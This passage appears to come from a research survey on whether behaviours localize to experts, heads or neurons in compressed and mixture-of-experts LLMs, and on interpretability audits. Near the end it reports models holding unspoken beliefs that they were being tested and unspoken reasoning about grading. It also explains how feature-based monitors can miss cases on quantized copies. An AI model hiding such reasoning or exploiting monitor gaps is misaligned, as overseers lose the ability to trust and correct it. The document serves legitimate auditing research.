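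A second test, on ordinary web text in ten languages, again found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but with mostly different members. In the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, the web committees had 28 members in total, 8 of which had also been in the same layer's committee on the exam questions. That overlap is larger than chance would give, but too small to suggest that a fixed group handles all language.

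To test whether the committee is necessary, Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed its members in one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than 35%. When the model did answer, it was right 5% to 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Suppression therefore seems to cause a general malfunction as well as a loss of knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare these results with the effect of suppressing random experts or other heavily used ones.

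*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) includes a control of this kind and reaches the opposite conclusion. The researchers grouped experts by their routing before removing any, then compared removing each group with removing the same number of random experts. The group that received the most routing weight was redundant. Across all the groups, routing weight predicted neither how much damage removal did nor how specific that damage was, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the most heavily used experts are necessary. The control makes this the stronger evidence, although the result covers one model.

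### How many experts a model can lose

Storing hundreds of experts takes a lot of memory, so engineers have tried to delete some of them. Wang, Tao and colleagues (*Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, 2026) began by measuring how similar the experts' outputs are. One of their measures applies the effective-number formula from the voting example to these similarities. In every layer of two models, the effective number was at most about 65% of the actual number of experts.

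The researchers then removed experts while trying to preserve the variety of outputs, and the router chose among the rest. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B. "Selected" is the better of their two methods.

| Experts removed per layer | Mathematics, selected | Mathematics, random | General tests, selected | General tests, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
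| A quarter | 78.6 | 48.9 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Half | 60.9 | 10.9 | 56.7 | 48.2 |

The model can do mathematics almost as well without a quarter of its experts, if the right ones are removed. For these tests, the researchers used sample mathematics problems to decide which experts to keep, so the deleted experts may have been important for other tasks. Mathematics benchmarks would probably not reveal the loss of the expert on Iranian geography, for example.

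Redundancy may be greater inside experts than between them. *Less is MoE* (2026) reports that a smaller Qwen model performed almost as well on most tasks after 25 to 50% of the neurons in its experts were removed. Removing the same share of whole experts ruined its performance on text-generation tasks. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) reports that nearly 40% of the internal channels carried negligible information in some experts, and far fewer did in others. Removing a whole expert can't reveal this variation, because it shows only whether the expert matters.

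Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons*, took advantage of this by saving neurons from the experts they deleted. They moved each neuron to the remaining expert with the most similar neuron, discarded those with no close match, and then merged similar neurons. With half its experts gone, Qwen2-57B scored 83.6, down from 86.1. An earlier method that only chose which experts to keep left it at 70.7. Mixtral, which has just eight experts per layer, fell further, from 80.9 to 70.8. Mixtral's experts often looked alike as wholes but didn't match neuron by neuron. Two experts can therefore contain near-copies of some neurons even if neither could replace the other.

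These studies delete experts permanently and measure average scores. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) instead removed experts that the router had just selected. In the layers tested among OLMoE's first ten, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, which lowers the probability of the correct token by less than about 8%. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431 nats, which lowers the probability by about 35%.

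The early layers evidently don't need most of their active experts, at least when only one layer is damaged. This is only weak evidence that the experts duplicate one another, because the residual stream still carries the token's information past the damaged layer. The experts might instead be adding something the model rarely needs. The other models tested didn't show the same concentration in the last layer, so that concentration may be specific to OLMoE.

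### Super experts

A few experts are far from redundant. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the early layers for experts with extremely large outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three, one in each of three consecutive layers. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, while the largest output of any other expert in the model was 63.5.

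The researchers skipped these "super experts" whenever the router chose them. As a control, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts. The scores are averages over several benchmarks, with harder ones for the two reasoning models.

| Model | Super experts / all experts | Intact | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 / 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |
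| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 3 / 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, not reasoning | 3 / 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 / 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 / 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |

Without its three super experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B repeated itself on mathematics problems until it reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1 without its super experts still predicted ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, but it could no longer solve any of the competition mathematics or coding problems. Removing super experts probably harms long reasoning most because each damaged prediction becomes part of the input for the next.

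Super experts may also account for some of the damage from random pruning. Removing a random quarter of the experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has a 58% chance of removing at least one of its three super experts, and removing half has an 88% chance. Random pruning ruined scores on mathematics but lowered scores on general tests much less, which fits this explanation. Ordinary experts could therefore be more replaceable than the random pruning results suggest.

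Super experts matter because they make the first token an attention sink, meaning that attention heads direct most of their attention to it. The router gives super experts exceptionally high scores on this token, and they write a few extremely large values into its residual stream. These values, called massive activations, cause the sink. They can be up to 100,000 times larger than typical values, and they persist through nearly all the later layers.

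A sink is useful because a head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when the head has nothing relevant to copy. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 10 and 99 other tokens a score of 0. The first token then gets 99.6% of the attention. If that token carries little information to copy, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If the first token's score drops to 0, each token gets 1%, and the head adds a blend of everything in the text. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention to the first token fell by roughly 90% across the layers.

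Super experts meet part of the definition of localization, since a very small group of experts is necessary for almost everything the model does. However, most tests removed the whole group at once, so they don't show that each expert is necessary. Mixtral is the clearest case because it has only one super expert.

Even a necessary super expert explains very little about any particular answer. The first token can't attend to later ones, so its internal state is the same in every prompt that starts with that token. If two prompts both begin with "When", a super expert produces the same output on that word in both. Patching that output from one prompt into the other would change nothing, although ablating it could ruin both answers. The super expert helps attention work in general, but it doesn't affect whether the model answers "Mary" or "John" in particular. The specificity test that Vaidyanathan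 and colleagues applied to circuits would detect this lack of specificity.

Super experts also differ from the standing committees. None of Qwen3-30B-A3B's three super experts appears in the committees that Wang, Xu and colleagues list for the model's early layers. This is expected because super experts act mainly on the first token, while Wang, Xu and colleagues normally measured routing at the last token.

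Mixture-of-experts models don't necessarily have super experts. Dense models also have massive activations and attention sinks, which sometimes depend on a single weight. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes newer designs that avoid both. One, Softpick, changes how heads turn scores into attention weights, and the developers of LongCat-Flash added training penalties against both. A frontier model built in these ways might have no super experts, and would then lack one of the most localized dependencies researchers have found.

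### Counting by token, neuron, expert or behaviour

The limit on active experts applies to each token separately, so a behaviour that extends over many tokens can involve more experts than the limit. If Kimi K3 selected 16 of its 896 routed experts at random for each token, a 100-token answer would use about 83% of the experts in every layer. Real routing is less random, so the figure is probably lower, but a long answer could still involve hundreds of experts per layer.

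On balance, the evidence suggests that neurons within an expert become cleaner as routing becomes sparser, with each responding to fewer unrelated features. A clean neuron gives an auditor a more precise target than an expert that handles several unrelated things. But the recombination results suggest that another expert may contain a near-copy of the neuron, so removing it doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour.

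Few studies have tested whether a whole behaviour depends on particular experts. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) compared the effect of removing one expert associated with a concept, such as religion or clock times, from one layer with that of removing a similar expert without the association. Across 64 prompts per concept, the effects did not reliably differ. The model may have compensated for the loss, although for clock times it was already 99.98% certain, which left little room for a drop. The researchers suggest removing whole paths of experts across layers next.

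Facts may be more localized. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looked for the experts behind individual facts using questions that a model answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Removing the experts identified for a question broke its answer significantly more often than removing random experts, though far from always. Removing experts identified for other questions did only slightly more damage than random removal, so the method mostly found experts specific to each question. The method worked much less well when the model knew the answer in more than 80% of the languages. Widely useful facts may have more spare copies, as the capacity argument would predict, but the paper treats the link between consistency and robustness as speculative.

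*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* provides the clearest case of localization, a group of experts specific to Arabic. It was the only one of the paper's proposed groups that passed the controlled tests. The others, for abilities such as mathematics and coding, were either redundant or entangled with one another. Sparse routing makes the computation on each token easier to trace, but in the models tested so far, most behaviours don't depend on a dedicated expert or group of experts.

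## Comparing models before and after compression

Researchers can directly compare models before and after distillation or quantization, because the teacher or the unquantized model usually still exists. They can remove a component from each version and see which version's performance drops more. If compression localizes behaviours, removing a single component should impair the compressed model more.

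### Distilled students depend more on each component

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token:

loss = average of KL(teacher ‖ student), with probabilities proportional to exp(logit / T)

A higher temperature T makes the less likely words count more. If three words have logits of 4, 2 and 0, the teacher's probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 2.

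In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 small with DistilGPT2, a public 6-layer student. Both models had to continue number sequences scattered among other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". The score was the logit of the next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. In each model, they found an attention head for each of three steps and replaced each head's output with an average over scrambled prompts. The logit columns in the table convert the percentages using each model's starting score, 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for the student.

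| Role of the ablated head | Score lost, GPT-2 | Score lost, DistilGPT2 | In logits, GPT-2 | In logits, DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Moves them to the last word | 42% | 73% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Works out the next number | 35% | 78% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The student depends more on each head than the teacher does, but percentage drops in score exaggerate the difference because the student starts from a lower score. Measured in logits, removing a head lowers the student's score by 7% to 62% more than it lowers the teacher's. Removing the whole circuit left both models with a score of about −0.3, so neither has a second circuit that can take over.

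The student also seems to have merged some functions. Its fifth MLP block resembles two successive blocks in the teacher, both of which help compute the next number. Another teacher block, which slightly favors repeating the last number, has no close match in the student. These matches are based on similar activation patterns, so they are weaker evidence than the ablations.

Haskins and Adams repeated the ablations on two other pairs, BERT with DistilBERT and Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-billion-parameter student called Minitron. Removing a single head or MLP block lowered the score by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in its student. The average rose from 6.3% to 16.9% in the BERT pair and from 0.8% to 2.2% in the Llama pair. But each student has half as many components as its teacher, so the average would double even if the sum of the effects stayed the same. The BERT figures are also hard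 to interpret because DistilBERT could barely do the task, scoring 0.49 on one sample of prompts and −0.17 on another.

The Llama pair gives the best evidence of localization, because the student, Minitron, scored slightly higher than its teacher, Llama (4.87 compared with 4.18). Removing any one of eight components in Minitron lowers its score by at least 20%, compared with two in Llama. Those two are the first two MLP blocks, which are equally critical in Minitron and probably serve almost every task. Minitron's other six are all in its last three layers, and removing the most important one lowers the score by 81%.

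With a lower cut-off, the models look much more alike. Haskins and Adams report that 2.27% of Minitron's components and 0.95% of Llama's each lower the score by more than 10% when removed, which is about 12 components in the student and 10 in the teacher. On a set of factual questions, the counts are about 10 and 7. Minitron therefore has about as many important components as Llama, but depends more heavily on several of them.

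### Depth as an alternative explanation

All three students have half their teacher's layers, so the concentration may come from their size rather than from imitation. A shallower model has fewer heads that could perform each step and fewer later layers that could compensate for damage. In GPT-2, two heads in the same layer carried the number-detection signal, and Haskins and Adams call one of them a likely backup. They found only one such head in the student. They attribute the students' fragility to having fewer parameters, which is consistent with the capacity argument.

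The effect of imitation is even harder to isolate in Minitron. Its developers deleted 16 of Llama's 32 layers, choosing the set whose removal least reduced accuracy on a benchmark, and then trained the remaining layers on 94 billion tokens to match the teacher's outputs. The deletion, rather than the training, could have removed the backups.

The missing control is a model with the student's design, trained on the same text without a teacher. If it were as fragile as the student, imitating the teacher would not be the cause of the fragility. A student the same size as its teacher would be another control. Kim and colleagues trained one in their work on repeated data, but they did not ablate its components.

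### One circuit lost and another kept

A student can also lose a circuit. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 on two well-studied tasks. On the Mary-and-John task, accuracy fell from 94.8% in the teacher to 35.2% in the student, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 26 heads in the original circuit, 19 are in the teacher's upper six layers, and no head in the student replaced those that attend to the right name. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the student favors whichever name appears more often, which in these prompts is always the wrong one.

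The other task was to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The student kept 87.7% of the teacher's performance on this task. Head 1 of layer 9 compares the years in the teacher, and head 1 of layer 4 in the student has almost the same attention pattern (a correlation of 0.945).

Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student actively remapped this circuit into its shallower stack. A simpler explanation may be that the student kept useful heads it started with. DistilGPT2's developers initialized it from every other layer of GPT-2, so its layer 4 could have begun as a copy of the teacher's layer 9. That would explain why the head has the same number in both models. The heads that Haskins and Adams matched for the three steps of the number task also have the same numbers within their layers, which is unlikely to be a coincidence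 with 12 heads in each layer.

If the student inherited these heads, a map of the teacher's circuit could help an auditor find the student's, provided the developer discloses which layers it copied. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the circuit works from the map or from perplexity, since perplexity rose by about 50% overall while one circuit failed and the other largely survived.

### The same student before and after imitation

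A comparison of one student before and after training holds size fixed. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, offer the nearest thing to this. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to teach students of 1 and 3 billion parameters two tasks: tracking which object is in which box, and working out what a character in a story believes. Their method adds an internal term to the usual loss:

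loss = task error + λ × Σ (1 − similarity of each matched pair of heads)

The similarity is 1 when two heads arrange a batch of prompts in the same way, even if their vectors have different lengths or orientations. The researchers matched heads whose removal lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so two matched heads could have different functions.

The table compares this method with ordinary training on the teacher's answers. Each cell gives the accuracy of the whole model, then its accuracy after every attention head outside the task's circuit is ablated.

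| Student and training | Boxes: whole model / circuit | Beliefs: whole model / circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, before training | 68% / 65% | 55% / 54% |
| 1B, teacher's answers | 75% / 66% | 60% / 55% |
| 1B, circuit distillation | 77% / 73% | 64% / 61% |
| 3B, before training | 72% / 70% | 58% / 56% |
| 3B, teacher's answers | 78% / 71% | 63% / 56% |
| 3B, circuit distillation | 82% / 79% | 65% / 65% |

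Training on the teacher's answers raised the whole model's accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, but the circuit's by at most 1 point. Most of the improvement must therefore have depended on heads outside the circuit. If imitation concentrated the behaviour in its existing components, one would expect the opposite. The behaviour may not have become more diffuse, however, because an equally small circuit could have formed among different heads. The experiment also didn't include a student trained on correct answers from another source, so extra training of any kind might have had the same effect.

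Circuit distillation concentrated the improvement in the chosen heads, partly because it updated only those heads. In the 1-billion-parameter student, the average similarity of matched heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. Their average causal effect on the box task about doubled. A developer could in principle use this method to put a behaviour where auditors know to look. However, the method requires a known circuit in the teacher, and Wadhwa and colleagues recommend ordinary distillation for making a generally capable small model. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) describes a later method that pools each model's most important heads instead of matching them one by one.

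Developers now often train a student model on a teacher model's written reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested whether this also transfers patterns of attention. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning written by a 7-billion-parameter model, then ran both models on 128 of the teacher's solutions. Certain heads in each model concentrate their attention on a few influential sentences, and after fine-tuning, the sentences the student's heads focused on matched the teacher's more closely. The student's size did not change, so training on the written text was enough to shift its attention. The researchers did no ablations, so the test doesn't show whether the reasoning depends on fewer heads than before.

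DeepSeek's merging of its specialists removes no layers, so these before-and-after comparisons are more relevant to it than the half-depth students are. The comparisons give no sign that imitation alone localizes behaviour.

### What rounding does to a finished model

Nearly all the internal studies of quantization concern rounding after training, which in its simplest form works on one row of a weight matrix at a time:

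step = largest weight in the row ÷ largest whole number the format allows

rounded weight = step × (weight ÷ step, rounded to a whole number)

With 4 bits, the largest whole number is 7. If the largest weight in a row is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3. If the row also contains a weight of 7, the step becomes 1, and every weight below 0.5 rounds to zero. Practical methods reduce this problem by setting a separate step for each smaller group of weights and choosing the rounding to preserve each layer's output.

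Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, used one such method, GPTQ, on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested their recall of facts. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 27% of the facts it had answered correctly before compression, and the other three models failed on about 12%. The right answer usually still ranked among the top few candidates. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero, and the right answer dropped thousands of places in the ranking.

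The researchers then examined the facts that each model lost at 4 bits. In the unrounded model, recall depended heavily on the early layers' state at the last word of the subject, such as the name of the country in a question about its capital. The 4-bit model depended on the same positions and layers, but less strongly. Patching in the unrounded model's state there often restored the right answer, so the later steps still worked. Zhou, Cao and colleagues call this failure signal degradation.

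The 2-bit model failed differently. Patching in the correct state no longer helped, and ablation gave a diffuse pattern with no critical positions. The researchers call this computation collapse. But the pattern is not evidence of diffuse causation, because the ablation measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In the 2-bit model that probability was already close to zero, so no removal could lower it much further.

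The two failures also responded differently to repairs. Keeping a few sensitive parts of the 4-bit models at higher precision recovered 34 to 68% of the lost facts, and amplifying the output of each model's most confident layer raised the range to 64 to 81%. Similar repairs did not work on the 2-bit models. Rounding only the first two of Llama's 32 layers to 2 bits destroyed 58% of the facts that the 4-bit model had kept.

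The damage also depended on which weights were rounded. With only the query and key weights rounded, which decide where heads attend, Llama still got 90% of the facts that full 4-bit rounding had lost right. With only the value weights rounded, which help determine what the heads copy, it got 54% right. Four-bit rounding therefore seems to degrade the information heads copy more than it changes where they attend. But these causal tests used whole layers and word positions, so they can't show whether the same individual heads remained necessary.

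### Neurons and features after rounding

Rounding has no consistent effect on localization at the level of neurons. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted pairs of neurons whose activations had a correlation above 0.8. At 4 bits, the count fell from about 907,000 to 782,000 in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, but rose from about 21,600 to 23,300 in Llama-2-7B. In both models, 8-bit rounding changed the count more than 4-bit rounding did, which would be surprising if lower precision caused the change. Correlation also doesn't show that one neuron could replace the other.

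They also counted salient neurons, whose estimated contribution to an answer was more than 80% of the highest in their layer. They did this for the first, middle and last layers, using a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
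| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that rounding makes small models involve more neurons and larger ones fewer, with Llama-2-7B as an exception. Without that model, the trend is based on two small models and two larger ones. The measure is also relative to the strongest neuron, so a change in that neuron alone can alter the count.

Individual features change more clearly. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) applied the same existing sparse autoencoder to a model's activations before and after simple rounding. A feature "survived" if its activity before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9, and was "damaged" if the correlation was below 0.5. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B.

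| Bits | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Features damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

With 7-bit rounding, perplexity improved even though 18.7% of the features no longer met the standard for survival. The improvement may be an artifact, because the unrounded model's perplexity was 459 in this test and 46 in a second one with more context, both high for a model of this size. The loss of features doesn't depend on the perplexity test, but it depends on the cut-off for survival. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, 62% of features survived 6-bit rounding with a cut-off of 0.9, and 80% with a cut-off of 0.8.

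Features with high peak activation were the most likely to survive. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Rare features were no more fragile than common ones of similar strength. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that rare features survived the removal of weights far better than frequent ones. A feature for a rare but distinctive trigger might therefore survive compression well, while a weak feature that is active in much ordinary text might not.

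Duan's 4-bit result looks much worse than that of Zhou, Cao and colleagues, who found that the same positions were still critical after compression. Duan used a cruder rounding method on a smaller model, which probably explains part of the difference. The two studies also measured different things, and a computation can follow the same route while many of the features along it become less exact. Duan did not test whether these less exact features still had the same causal effects.

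Blurring may do the most harm where a behaviour needs several features at once. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small, heavily quantized models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define. It suggests, but does not test, that single features stay usable while combinations of them become unreliable. If a definition needed five features and each was independently right 90% of the time, all five would be right only 59% of the time. The argument that rounding errors average out applies when components are added together, not when every component must be right.

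### Outlier features and super weights

Rounding activations is harder than rounding weights because of outlier features, which are coordinates of the residual stream with values far larger than the rest. Suppose most values in a vector are about 1 and one is 100. With 8 bits, the step between rounded values is 100/127, or about 0.8, so a value of 1 becomes 0.8. With 4 bits, the step is about 14, so all the values near 1 become zero.

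Engineers can avoid this by rotating the vector before rounding it. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a suitable rotation spreads the outlier of 100 evenly, adding or subtracting about 1.6 at each coordinate. They build the reverse rotation into the next weights, so the rotation alone doesn't change the model's output. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) describes such rotations as removing privileged coordinates.

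Rotation spreads the outlier across coordinates but doesn't make the computation more diffuse, because the same single direction still carries it. The heads and MLP neurons keep their roles if the rotation applies only to the residual stream. An auditor who had recorded which coordinates mattered in the original model would have to apply the same rotation to that record.

Some dense models have an even more localized dependence, on a single weight out of billions, called a super weight. Setting it to zero leaves the model unable to write coherent text. A super weight is typically in an early MLP block. Like super experts, it produces a massive activation and explains very little about any one behaviour.

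Careful quantization tends to preserve dependencies like these because it gives sensitive weights more bits. Zhou, Cao and colleagues protected only the weights with the most extreme outliers, which raised the average precision from 4 to 4.1 bits and recovered 40% of the lost facts in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B.

### Training at low precision

None of these studies tests a model whose weights were rounded during training, as they were for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. Such training can adjust the other weights to the rounding, so the blurring that Duan measured might not occur. In theory, it could spread or concentrate causation, but there is no direct evidence for either outcome.

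Any effect would also be uneven, because Kimi K3's 4-bit format does not apply to the attention layers, which contain most of the components in published circuits. Researchers could test for an effect by finishing the training of one small mixture-of-experts model with and without rounding, then counting how many experts and neurons they must remove from each version to destroy the same behaviour.

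### Which copy an audit covers

Half-depth distillation and rounding after training mostly affect the copies people use, not the largest models. A developer may offer a small distilled model alongside its largest one, and anyone can download an open-weight model and round its weights.

For a model like Kimi K3, an auditor can inspect the 4-bit weights that users run. An audit of an uncompressed model is less certain to apply to a copy rounded later. Rounding to 4 bits will probably leave the main route of a computation unchanged, at least in models of around 8 billion parameters. Larger models may tolerate rounding less well, since Gupta and colleagues found that these models compensate for less of the damage it causes.

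Monitors that depend on exact feature values are more at risk. Suppose an auditor sets an alarm that goes off when a feature exceeds a set level in the original model. If the feature's activity in the rounded copy correlates at 0.7 with its activity in the original, the two share only about half their variance, and the alarm could miss cases or go off wrongly even if the copy has good perplexity. The auditor would need to recalibrate the alarm on the rounded copy and repeat the most important ablations there, which takes much less work than searching for the circuit again.

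A distilled student model needs its own audit because it may have lost the teacher's circuit, merged parts of it, or come to depend on a single attention head where the teacher had a backup.

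## What audits of large models have found and what each trend predicts

Most circuit searches have covered models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but a few teams have looked for mechanisms in much larger ones. An early attempt, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), examined how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions, and in particular how it selects the matching letter after identifying the correct answer.

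The standard tools, including activation patching, still worked at this size and pointed to a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that produce the letter. The researchers could also compress the heads' queries, keys and values into far fewer dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. The remaining dimensions partly encoded an option's place in the list, such as third.

When the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels, this account explained only part of what the heads did. An auditor who tested only ordinary questions could have thought the explanation was complete. The small set of components also handles only the last step of answering, so finding them doesn't show whether the knowledge behind the answer is localized.

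### How an attribution graph works

Anthropic researchers later replaced a model's MLP neurons with learned features that are easier to interpret, then traced how those features affect one another (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). They applied the method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

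feature activations = JumpReLU(encoder × residual stream)

imitated MLP output at layer L = Σ decoder × feature activations, summing over layers up to L

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the error in the imitated outputs plus a penalty on feature activity, so only about a hundred features are active at each token. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features in total.

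The graph can make causation look more localized than it is in the model, because one feature can write to many layers. If ten successive MLP blocks each add a little to the same concept, a single feature may replace all ten contributions.

A replacement model uses features in place of neurons. The best replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

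To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the remaining mismatch by adding back, at each layer and token, the difference between the real MLP output and the imitated one. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. An attribution graph shows these contributions.

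In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the word's first letter, and from there to the answer.

A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

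### What the graphs leave out

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing connections but no incoming ones. If an error node contributes to the answer, the auditor learns that something at that layer mattered, but not what it represented or what caused it. An exact match in output is therefore weak evidence that the graph explains much of the mechanism.

The analysis may miss more of the causes of diffuse behaviours than of localized ones. The training penalty discourages faint activity in many features, and pruning keeps the strongest influences. If a behaviour depends on hundreds of faint contributions, many could end up in the error nodes and others could be pruned, while a few strong causes would remain in the graph.

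Freezing attention also hides causes that act by changing where heads attend. The word "National" had almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend. A graph with frozen attention also would not show a backup head changing its attention after an ablation. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a method from July 2025 that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

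To check the graphs, the researchers changed the activity of selected features in the original model and compared the effects with those the graphs predicted. The two generally matched, with some deviations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

Sparse autoencoders also lose information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder of the time at one layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could lose more information.

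### Audits that describe activity in text

Anthropic's more recent tools skip the graph and translate a model's internal state into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model for this. One receives the residual stream vector at a single token, from a middle-to-late layer, and writes a description. The other sees only the description and tries to recover the vector:

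loss = average of ‖original vector − reconstructed vector‖²

The first copy gets a higher reward when its description allows a more accurate reconstruction. This loss doesn't require the description to be true or readable. The description stays readable because the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalize them for drifting too far.

Researchers used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker, and they mentioned the other language well before the model wrote in it. This led the researchers to trace the behaviour to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They did not identify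 any individual head or neuron in the process.

The descriptions also revealed cases where Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Nobody can check such a belief directly, but the descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluation transcripts than for transcripts of real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the method found unspoken reasoning about grading during training.

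The descriptions are sometimes false. They may name a king whom the text never mentions, for example, although the general topic is usually right. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the vectors, so the descriptions could omit a weak but important signal.

Causal tests of the descriptions gave mixed results. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the edit into a change in the vector, and applied it at one token. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may be "diffuse across tokens", that another layer may matter more, or that the reconstruction may be inaccurate, but they did not determine which explanation was right.

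### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift at Anthropic from trying to fully explain neural networks to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

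Models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal fewer problems to safety teams. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate why its models misbehaved in real incidents.

The shift is weak evidence about how causes are distributed in frontier models. A complete account could be difficult partly because causes are diffuse, but also because there are so many features or because the tools are poor.

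Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress on them.

### Clear neurons can still share a job

While these teams were moving away from full explanation, other researchers grew more optimistic about it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) had one main job, and about 7% had two related jobs. Dense and mixture-of-experts models looked roughly similar, and Cammarata reports similar results for Kimi K3.

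That similarity conflicts with the studies in which sparser routing gave cleaner neurons. The methods differ, though, and Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on how much weak activity the auditor counts and what the auditor treats as "one thing".

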